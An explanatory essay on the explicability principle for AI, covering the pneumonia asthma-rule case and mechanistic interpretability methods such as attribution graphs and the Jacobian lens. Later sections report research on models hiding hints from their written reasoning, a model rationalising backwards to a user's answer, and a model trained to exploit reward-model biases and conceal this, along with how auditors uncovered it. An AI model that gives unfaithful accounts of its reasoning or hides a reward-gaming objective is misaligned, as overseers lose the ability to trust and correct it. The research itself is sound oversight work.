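# Can a principle of explicability for AI be sustained without mechanistic explanations?

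## What does the principle of explicability say?

The principle of explicability is the ethical requirement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system be intelligible, meaning that people can find out how it works, and that someone be accountable for the way it works. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) proposed it under that name in *AI4People*, adding it to four principles that medical ethicists already used. The European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted the resulting framework in its 2019 guidelines.

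Many AI systems are hard to explain to anyone. An engineer can often show that a system performs well without being able to say how it got from a particular patient's records to a prediction. Requiring that explanation would rule out a lot of useful technology, but if the principle requires less, it may not require much.

### Forty-seven principles and a leftover

AI4People was a European forum on the social impact of AI, launched in February 2018. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired its committee of twelve experts. So many organisations had already issued lists of AI principles that another risked merely adding to their number. Floridi and Cowls (2019), restating the same analysis in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, add that with enough lists available, an organisation could choose whichever it liked best. The committee therefore compared existing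 lists. It chose six recent ones from reputable organisations, all about AI in society at large rather than in one industry. Together they contained 47 principles, not counting items about research practice or an organisation's internal aims.

The committee sorted the 47 principles using a scheme from bioethics called principlism. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, ask doctors to weigh four principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), respect for autonomy (let people decide about their own treatment) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Most of the principles in the six documents fit this scheme easily. Privacy and warnings about an AI arms race went under non-maleficence. Autonomy came to mean that people should choose which decisions to delegate to a machine and be able to take them back, as a pilot can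 switch off the autopilot. Justice covered biased training data and the sharing of AI's economic gains.

The demands that did not fit were to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for those decisions. According to Floridi and colleagues, all six documents refer to these demands, but the wording varies a good deal.

| Document | Wording that the authors merged into "explicability" |
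|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (Future of Life Institute) | "transparency" |
| Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI | neither paper quotes a term |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, second version (IEEE, an engineers' association) | "transparency" and "accountability" |
| Statement of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | "accountability" in the 2018 paper, "transparency" in the 2019 one |
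| Report of the UK House of Lords AI Committee | "intelligibility" |
| Tenets of the Partnership on AI | "understandable and interpretable" |

The Montreal entry is a little odd, since the 2019 paper still lists that declaration among the documents that contain the principle. The European entry is odder, because Floridi's two papers label the same statement with words that mean different things. A company can publish all its code without anyone taking responsibility for the results, and a hospital director can take responsibility for a system that nobody at the hospital understands.

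Floridi and colleagues give explicability two parts: intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They argue that the two together make it possible to apply and fulfil the four older principles. To make sure that AI does good and avoids harm, people must understand what good or harm it is doing. To decide sensibly whether to delegate a decision, a person must know how the AI would act in her place. And to do justice after something has gone wrong, a society must hold the right people or organisations responsible, which takes some understanding of why it went wrong.

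That argument doesn't specify what sort of understanding is enough. A hospital could learn a lot about the good or harm a system does by counting recoveries and deaths, without examining the system's internal workings. Knowing how the system would act requires predicting its behaviour. Only the point about responsibility clearly requires knowing *why* something happened, and even there the 2018 paper calls for no more than "some understanding". Yet the paper also recommends that individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process" when an AI system makes socially significant decisions, which seems to require more.

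### The asthma rule

One medical project shows what can go wrong when people use a system they cannot explain. In the mid-1990s a group of clinicians and computer scientists, mostly at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, planned to train models to estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment costs less, and low-risk patients are often better off away from hospital infections. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project's most accurate model never reached patients and tries a newer method on the old data.

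*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the records, which cover 14,199 adults treated as inpatients for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 American states in the late 1980s. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that they thought might be relevant to survival, including age, blood pressure, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. Just under 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 cases and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

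The project's researchers tried eight methods, and Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. On the 14,199 records, the gap was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues measured how many of the patients predicted to survive had in fact died, and on those same records all eight methods came within 1% of one another. The network's lead was therefore substantial on some data and slight on other data, which matters when people tell this story as a hard choice between accuracy and understanding.

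One of the weaker methods was a program that learned if-then rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. He remarks that nobody needs medical training to find this suspicious. The researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next project meeting.

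The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to watch their breathing and seek help early. The rule described the records correctly, because prompt and aggressive treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

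It would still have been dangerous, because the group meant to use the predictions to decide who should get hospital care. The records showed how asthmatics fared with intensive treatment, but the admission decision depends on how they would fare without it. Asthmatics rated low-risk could have been sent home without the treatment that had made them look low-risk. Testing on the 4,352 held-back patients could not have exposed the problem. Those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same sort of care, so rating asthmatics low-risk would have counted as accurate.

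In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described the rule-learning program and warned that the database held only inpatients. Any model trained on it therefore relied on the assumption that patients who did well in hospital would do no worse at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. But the paper does not mention the asthma rule, and a general warning about missing outpatients would not have given anyone a reason to look at asthma in particular.

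Caruana and colleagues are sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they inferred this from what the rule learner had found in the data, not from inspecting the network. They could have repaired the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics or deleting the asthma variable. They decided against using it because it might have learned other patterns that they had not noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and looked safe in the records. The researchers had no good way to check the network for such patterns, so they went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing one number.

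The worry about unnoticed patterns turned out to have some substance. For the 2015 paper Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each variable $x_j$, such as age or asthma, gets its own curve $f_j$, which shows how much each value of that variable adds to or subtracts from the risk score. A few pairs of variables also get a joint term $f_{ij}$. The model adds all of this to a baseline $\beta_0$, and the function $g$ links the total to a probability of death. A doctor can look at the curves one by one, and can redraw or delete one that makes no medical sense. The model scored an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia records, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so making it readable did not reduce its accuracy. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it had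 also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, though they present this as something to investigate.

The network harmed no patients, because the group never used it on them. None of the patterns is an error in itself, and whether the model is fit for use depends on its intended purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care would be right to count asthma as lowering the risk.

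### Why the network was opaque

Suppose a physician writes a rule for the emergency room: if systolic blood pressure is below 60, admit the patient. Anyone who knows the terms can see how the measurement leads to the decision. The physician can also explain why she chose that threshold.

By contrast, the network that Cooper and colleagues trained had 63 inputs (the 46 variables, with 17 of them entered in two forms), eight intermediate units, one output and about 600 numerical weights. Each intermediate unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function, and the output unit does much the same with their results. A training procedure, rather than a person, set the weights. It started from arbitrary values and adjusted them over 20,000 passes through the data to bring the output closer to the recorded outcomes.

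All of the arithmetic is visible, and a patient person with a calculator could work through it for any case, but no single weight stands for "asthma lowers risk". The asthma input is summed with dozens of others, and because of the curved functions, its effect on the result depends on the other inputs. What the network has learned about asthma is spread over many weights that also carry what it has learned about age, blood pressure and everything else. Cooper and colleagues call this black-box character a weakness of the method, because it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lack. Today's networks are many orders of magnitude larger.

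A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output, so the same system can be opaque to a patient and clear to its developer. Opacity also comes in degrees. The rule learner's output could be read one rule at a time, but the rulesets in the 1997 study had 90 to 427 rules, and the program resolved conflicts between rules by a weighted vote. Few doctors would keep all that in their heads. Unlike the physician's rule, a learned rule also has no author who can explain why it is there. The asthma rule was easy to read, but making sense of it required a meeting with doctors.

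### Four things that people call an explanation

A *mechanistic explanation* explains a system's output by describing its internal parts and the causal steps between them. For the 2015 model, it would list the curves that raised or lowered one patient's score and how much each contributed. For the network, it would have to describe what the intermediate units respond to and how they push the estimate up or down. Both explanations would be about the system, not the disease. Caruana and colleagues note that their readable model still rests on correlations, and that human experts have to work out the medical causes.

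A person who asks for an explanation can receive something other than a mechanistic explanation, and much of the dispute over explicability is about whether these alternatives are good enough.

- A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the input would have changed the output: "without asthma, this patient would have received a higher risk score."
- *Justifying reasons* are considerations that bear on whether a decision was right, as distinct from the causes that produced it: asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, so this patient belongs in hospital.
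- *Reliability evidence* shows, from testing and use, that a system's outputs are right often enough, without an account of why; the error rates on the 4,352 test patients are evidence of this kind.

It also matters who is asking. The *level of use* is the position from which someone deals with a system, and four positions are enough for most purposes. The developer builds the system, as Caruana and his co-workers did. An auditor, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety board, checks a system that others have built. The professional user works with it, like the physician deciding on an admission. The person affected is the patient who is admitted or sent home. Floridi and Cowls divide people more coarsely when they say that explicability includes intelligibility for both experts, such as product designers and engineers, and non-experts, such as patients and business customers. They do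 not say whether the two groups should get the same kind of explanation.

Levels of use are easy to confuse with levels of description, which are different ways of describing the same system. One can describe the pneumonia network by its purpose (it estimates the probability of death), its algorithm (weighted sums and curved functions) or its hardware (Cooper and colleagues trained it on a DEC Alpha workstation in about a day). None of these descriptions is tied to a particular person. A patient may want to hear about the algorithm, and a developer may need only the purpose for some tasks. The claim that patients need no mechanistic explanation is about what people in that position are owed, and it does not follow from the fact that the system can also be described by its purpose.

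### The two questions at issue

Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, applies both parts of the principle to an imagined case in which a hospital doctor is offered a model like the one from the 1990s. The model fails the intelligibility part because the people who decide on admissions have no access to the logic behind its estimates. It also threatens accountability, because if it led to the systematic neglect of some group of patients, its opacity would make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

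Where nobody can supply a mechanistic explanation, defenders of the principle can adopt a *flexible reading*, on which it asks for different explanations at different levels of use and need not ask for a mechanistic one at any of them. The doctor might need only reliability evidence and a list of known weak spots, and the patient only justifying reasons from the doctor. The pneumonia case makes this reading harder to accept, because the network had good test results and the researchers who knew it best still would not use it.

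The other question is whether explicability is a principle at all. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that it serves the other four principles, and some critics conclude that those four are enough and that explicability is only a means to them. Others, including the philosopher Scott Robbins, think the demand is misdirected, whether people call it explicability, explainability, transparency or understandability.

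## Where are mechanistic explanations of AI available, and where are they missing?

What the flexible reading gives up depends on which mechanistic explanations are available. The readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 has a complete one, because a doctor can list every curve and number behind a patient's score. Researchers can explain part of what happens inside the large language models behind today's chatbots, but only on some short prompts. Each prompt takes them hours and requires access to the network's internal values, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

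### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for mechanistic explanations of AI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

A model-level explanation covers the network itself and not the product around it. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A chatbot adds a procedure for picking tokens one after another, and often search tools, standing instructions or other models. Mechanistic work explains the probabilities, so it may explain little of a product's behavior when the product adds many other components to the network.

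An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that are really in the network. "It wants to please the user" might predict a chatbot's replies quite well without identifying anything inside it. A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies the relevant parts and follows their effects step by step from input to output, without unexplained gaps, so neither a correlation nor a statement of the system's purpose counts. An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could prove it wrong. For example, if an internal part is supposed to carry the information "Texas", suppressing it should change answers that depend on Texas.

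An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still misdescribe how the network produces them. Suppose two pupils both answer 95 to the same sum, one by carrying the one and the other by counting on her fingers. An account of the first pupil's method would predict the second pupil's answers perfectly but misdescribe how she got them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. An explanation has what they call *explanatory faithfulness* to the degree that its intermediate steps match the network's.

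As with the pneumonia network, someone who can redo every multiplication does not yet have an explanation. An explanation has to compress the arithmetic enough for a person to grasp it, and what it can leave out depends on what the person wants to use it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a similar maxim, that one can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision.

### Tracing one answer

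One of the best documented methods for explaining language models mechanistically comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

Models of this kind consist of many layers, each with two main components. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position. The MLP's neurons are much like the intermediate units of the pneumonia network, but there are far more of them. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept across several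 of them. This makes neurons poor parts for an explanation, so the method begins by looking for better ones.

To find them, the researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It has millions of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. (The older *sparse autoencoder* also looks for features, but it reproduces the network's activity at one point, whereas a transcoder reproduces what a component does to its input. That makes it easier to follow one feature's effect on the next.) Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones:

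$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ turns it into feature activities $a^{\ell}$, and the JumpReLU function sets every value below a threshold to zero. The decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ turn the active features into $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, an estimate of what the real MLP put out, $y^{\ell}$. Training adjusts the matrices to make the following loss as small as possible:

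$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The left-hand sum measures how far the copy is from the original. On its own, it would favor an accurate copy even if that copy were as unreadable as the original. The right-hand sum penalizes active features. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The constant $c$ controls how quickly the function levels off, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token.

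The loss has no term for human concepts, so the researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at passages of text on which it is active. For many features, the label seems obvious.

They then build a graph for one prompt. They put the features in place of the MLPs, add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. With the corrections in, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the real model. It also becomes simple enough for the effect of one feature on another to be a single number:

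$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each arrow in the graph represents the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$, which is the activity of $s$ times the total weight of the direct paths between them. The total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows leading into it. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Discarding the weak ones reduces the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and the researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

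Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". This is evidence that Haiku had not simply memorised the sentence. The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route only partly explains the answer.

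This is still a hypothesis drawn from the substitute, which might reach the same answer by a different route from the real model. To test it, the researchers changed the features in the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" mostly alone, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that something playing the role of "Texas" helped cause the original answer. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, since some of them agree with the graph automatically because of how the intervention works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

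The evidence on addition is more mixed. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Haiku that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 produced 91, when by the same logic the answer should have been 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

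### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The figure is rough, because the prompts were not chosen systematically and the method's inventors judged the results themselves, but they have no obvious reason to understate it.

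Other measurements fit that picture. The Haiku transcoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so about a fifth of what the MLPs put out is missing from the copy. That isn't the same as saying that four fifths of the computation is understood, because errors build up from layer to layer and the transcoder doesn't cover attention at all. On a smaller 18-layer research model, where the error was only about 11.5%, Ameisen and colleagues ran the copy without any corrections. It chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (They had kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, which makes this a fairly demanding test.)

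The substitute model's response to interference matches the real model's less closely as the effects pass through more layers. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After more layers, they differed widely. So a claim such as "these features promoted that answer" may be sound even if the detailed route in the graph is wrong.

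Some of the failures involve prompts that look easy. Asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku correctly picked B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model determined which option was correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. When Haiku refused a scrambled request to write password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers had labelled features "say X" throughout, but when they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

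Feature labels are a weak point in general. Ameisen and colleagues could check features for two-digit addition against all 10,000 possible problems, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. For instance, they had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't check a feature labelled "harmful request" exhaustively in this way.

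Mechanistic explanation is also laborious. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and each graph explains one token of output. At two hours a token, a 300-token reply would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, though most of those tokens would hardly be worth tracing. The company acknowledges that the method would have to scale to the thousands of words that current models write when they reason through a problem.

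Researchers have begun to close some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover why attention goes where it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method that finds the signals directing attention in a single run of the network, without a substitute model. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the graphs.

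In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave them a lower priority in their research. A simple classifier trained on the network's raw activity detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers built on the autoencoder's features, especially for kinds of request that were not in its training data. The result concerns how useful features are and leaves open whether a given graph is accurate, but it removed one of the main practical reasons for expecting the approach to succeed.

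None of this would have settled the worry that kept the pneumonia network out of hospitals, which was about what else it had learned besides the asthma pattern. A graph for one patient would not have shown that, because finding it requires knowing the connections that hold across all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret those connections and had some success in narrow domains such as addition, but mostly found them hard to understand, since millions of features share the same channels and many strong-looking connections join features that are never active together.

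### The words a model is disposed to say

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, turns a model's internal state at any layer into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It is faster than methods that trace the model's computation step by step, but it does not show those steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

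The idea is to nudge the internal state $x_p^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$ very slightly and to see how the final state $x_q^{\text{final}}$ changes at every position $q$ from $p$ onwards. A Jacobian is the table of all such responses. On a single prompt it would mix up what the state means in general with what the model happens to be doing with it there, so Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and a thousand prompts:

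$$J_{\ell} = \underset{\text{prompts},\; p \le q}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial x_q^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_p^{\ell}}$$

The list comes from multiplying an internal state by $J_{\ell}$ and then by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into words. Once the averaging is done, each new reading requires one matrix multiplication per layer and no hand labelling.

The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model answered 6. They repeated this on 50 factual prompts with one unstated intermediate step, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the alternative in 54% of trials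 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The part of the model's internal activity that the lens detects, which the paper calls the J-space, never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in that activity, but it has a disproportionate effect on the model's reasoning. In a further experiment with 90 prompts, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped that part from feeding back into the J-space.

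But a good deal of processing bypasses the J-space. When the model was shown a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its lens readings whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when it was asked to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish. It would therefore have been wrong to take the "Spanish" in the reading for the cause of the Spanish continuation. In a broader test, where one swapped concept had to serve many different questions, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength.

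The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they are related. Some readings make no sense to anyone. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, it supplies pieces of a mechanistic explanation, because it identifies real parts of the network with tested effects but few of the steps in between. All of these results also come from Anthropic, whose models they describe. Anthropic published invited commentary from outside experts alongside the paper, which is useful but does not replicate the results.

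### Heat maps and importance scores

Long before researchers traced circuits in chatbots, software could attach an "explanation" to a prediction by scoring its inputs. Feature-importance scores might rank a patient's age as the largest influence on her risk estimate and her blood pressure as the second largest. The "features" here are inputs, not the internal units of a transcoder. A heat map does the same for an image by colouring the pixels that most influenced the prediction.

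For the additive pneumonia model, such a score *is* a mechanistic explanation, since it reports the contributions that the model adds up. A neural network mixes its inputs, so a single number for "asthma" summarises how the output varies with that input, near this patient or on average, and leaves out the computation in between. Two networks with quite different internal workings can produce identical scores. Still, the Pittsburgh group might have noticed the problem from a surprising negative number next to "asthma", though it would only have been a clue about the network's behaviour.

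Some heat maps also barely depend on the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so an informative map should change beyond recognition. Maps from simple gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even after the upper layers had been randomised. They still outlined the object in the picture, much as an edge detector would. A radiologist who saw such an outline around a tumour might well take it as evidence that the network had relied on the tumour for the right reason.

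Passing this test shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but not that it identifies the steps by which the network used those pixels.

### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before each answer, in plain language that a patient could read. This appears to provide what the principle of explicability requires, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi class reading such a chain as a system-level explanation, not a mechanistic one. The system produces the text on the way to its answer, and how the network produces each token remains unexplained.

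A model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so if it writes down an intermediate result and then uses it, the written result is one of the causes of the answer. But the text may omit other causes.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, measured how often that happens. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it or a note in the file's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer systems, but the study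 still shows that a fluent and relevant argument can omit what tipped the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related failure by examining Haiku's internal computation. The model was given a maths problem along with the user's suggested answer. Its written solution presented the steps in forward order, but the graph indicated that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it.

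Gurnee and colleagues deliberately produced a mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the cause of its choice. They found pairs of options between which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as better animal welfare against lower food costs, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had not preferred. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Those arguments can't have been the reason for the choice, because the experimenters had made it. Just after the forced choice, the lens often showed the word "BUT" in capitals, which did not appear in the reply. Someone who asks a chatbot "why did you say that?" is asking for reasons after the answer, which are a different case from reasoning that comes before it.

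A model's written reasoning is evidence of how it reached an answer, and often the only evidence an ordinary user has. It can also give reasons that justify the answer, which a reader can assess without knowing what caused the output. Whether those reasons are enough for explicability is a separate question from whether the text accurately describes the mechanism.

### Who can get what

Four kinds of obstacle stand between people and a mechanistic explanation, and arguments about explicability tend to run them together.

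Few kinds of mechanistic explanation are impossible in principle. No explanation can cover every weight and still be short enough to understand, and no single explanation suits every purpose, because someone has to choose what to leave out. No one has shown that large networks cannot be explained, but it is an open question whether people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the view that they can the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They present it as a conjecture and say that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it. The Dallas and spider cases support it for simple steps, but the uninterpretable correction terms leave room for doubt about the rest.

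Researchers don't yet know how to interpret the parts of a network's computation that the identified features miss, how to describe everything a network has learned rather than explain a single answer, or how to explain products that combine several models. Other explanations are possible but take too much work to produce for every decision. A company might trace a dozen important failures by hand, but not every reply to every customer.

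The remaining obstacle is that companies withhold what the methods need. Graphs and lens readings both require access to the network's internal activity, and computing graphs and Jacobians also requires the weights. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies cannot produce a graph or a lens reading. This obstacle does not exist for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone generate graphs for several of these models.

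An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests how much access helps an auditor. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the programs that score models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed. Because that team also lacked the training data, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from seeing inside the network. Lindsey's and Gurnee's groups both later found internal signs of the objective in the same model. In Lindsey's study, a feature for those biases was active in all 100 ordinary dialogues examined. But both groups already knew what the model was hiding, which a real auditor would not.

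The professional user and the person affected usually have even less access to the weights. A doctor who uses a commercial chatbot can change the question and see whether the answer changes, which gives her a counterfactual explanation. Her patient may not know that a model was involved. Even with open weights, neither would gain much from a raw graph with tens of thousands of arrows. They would need an expert to shorten it, and would have to trust the expert's choice of what to leave out.

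| Level of use | Readable model, such as the 2015 pneumonia model | Large language model | Main obstacle to a mechanistic explanation of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the weights | Every curve and contribution | Partial graphs for some short prompts; lens readings; tests by intervention | Unsolved for most of the computation; too costly for every output |
| Auditor with partial access | The same, if the developer hands over the model | Behavioural tests and written reasoning; graphs or lens readings only where the developer grants access to the internals | Withheld; with full access, the same as for the developer |
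| Professional using a product | The curves and the breakdown of a patient's score | Answers, written reasoning and the effect of changing the input | Withheld; with open weights, skill and time |
| Person affected | The breakdown of her own score, if someone passes it on | Whatever the professional or the company passes on | Withheld, and dependent on someone else to obtain and translate it |

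## What can the principle ask for where no mechanistic explanation exists?

The independent expert group on AI set up by the European Commission faced this problem when it adopted the principle of explicability. It published its guidelines on 8 April 2019, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wanted developers to be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and wanted decisions to be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect, because nobody can properly contest a decision without such information.

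The group conceded that explaining why a model produced a particular output "is not always possible". It wrote that these "black box" systems may require "other explicability measures", such as traceability, auditability and telling users openly what the system can do (the passage is reproduced on the web page *Explicability*). Traceability means keeping records of the data, how people gathered and labelled them, the algorithms and the system's decisions. PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, notes that such records help people find out later why a decision was wrong. Auditability means that someone can examine the system and its records. *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (Ursin, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) also quotes the group's view that the need for explicability is "highly dependent on the context and the severity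 of the consequences" of a wrong output.

These measures would have been of some use in the pneumonia project. Good records would have shown that every training case was an inpatient, and an auditor could have asked what treatment those patients had received. But the group wrote only that such measures "may be required". It didn't argue that good records and honest marketing make a system explicable, so defenders of the flexible reading need their own argument.

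### An argument from purposes

The best one starts from what people want explanations for.

1. The principle requires explanations because people need them for certain purposes.
2. Those purposes differ between levels of use.
3. People can achieve some of those purposes without an account of the mechanism.
4. So where people have only purposes of that kind, the principle need not demand a mechanistic explanation.

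The conclusion follows, but it is narrower than the flexible reading, on which the principle need not demand a mechanistic explanation at *any* level. A defender of that reading would have to show that developers and auditors can do without one too.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things a person may want after an automated decision about her. She may want to understand why it was made, to have grounds for contesting it, or to know what to change to get a better result next time. They hold that none of these requires explaining the system's internal logic. This is plausible for contesting the decision and for getting a better result. It is less plausible for understanding why the decision was made, because in one sense of "why" she is asking about the internal steps.

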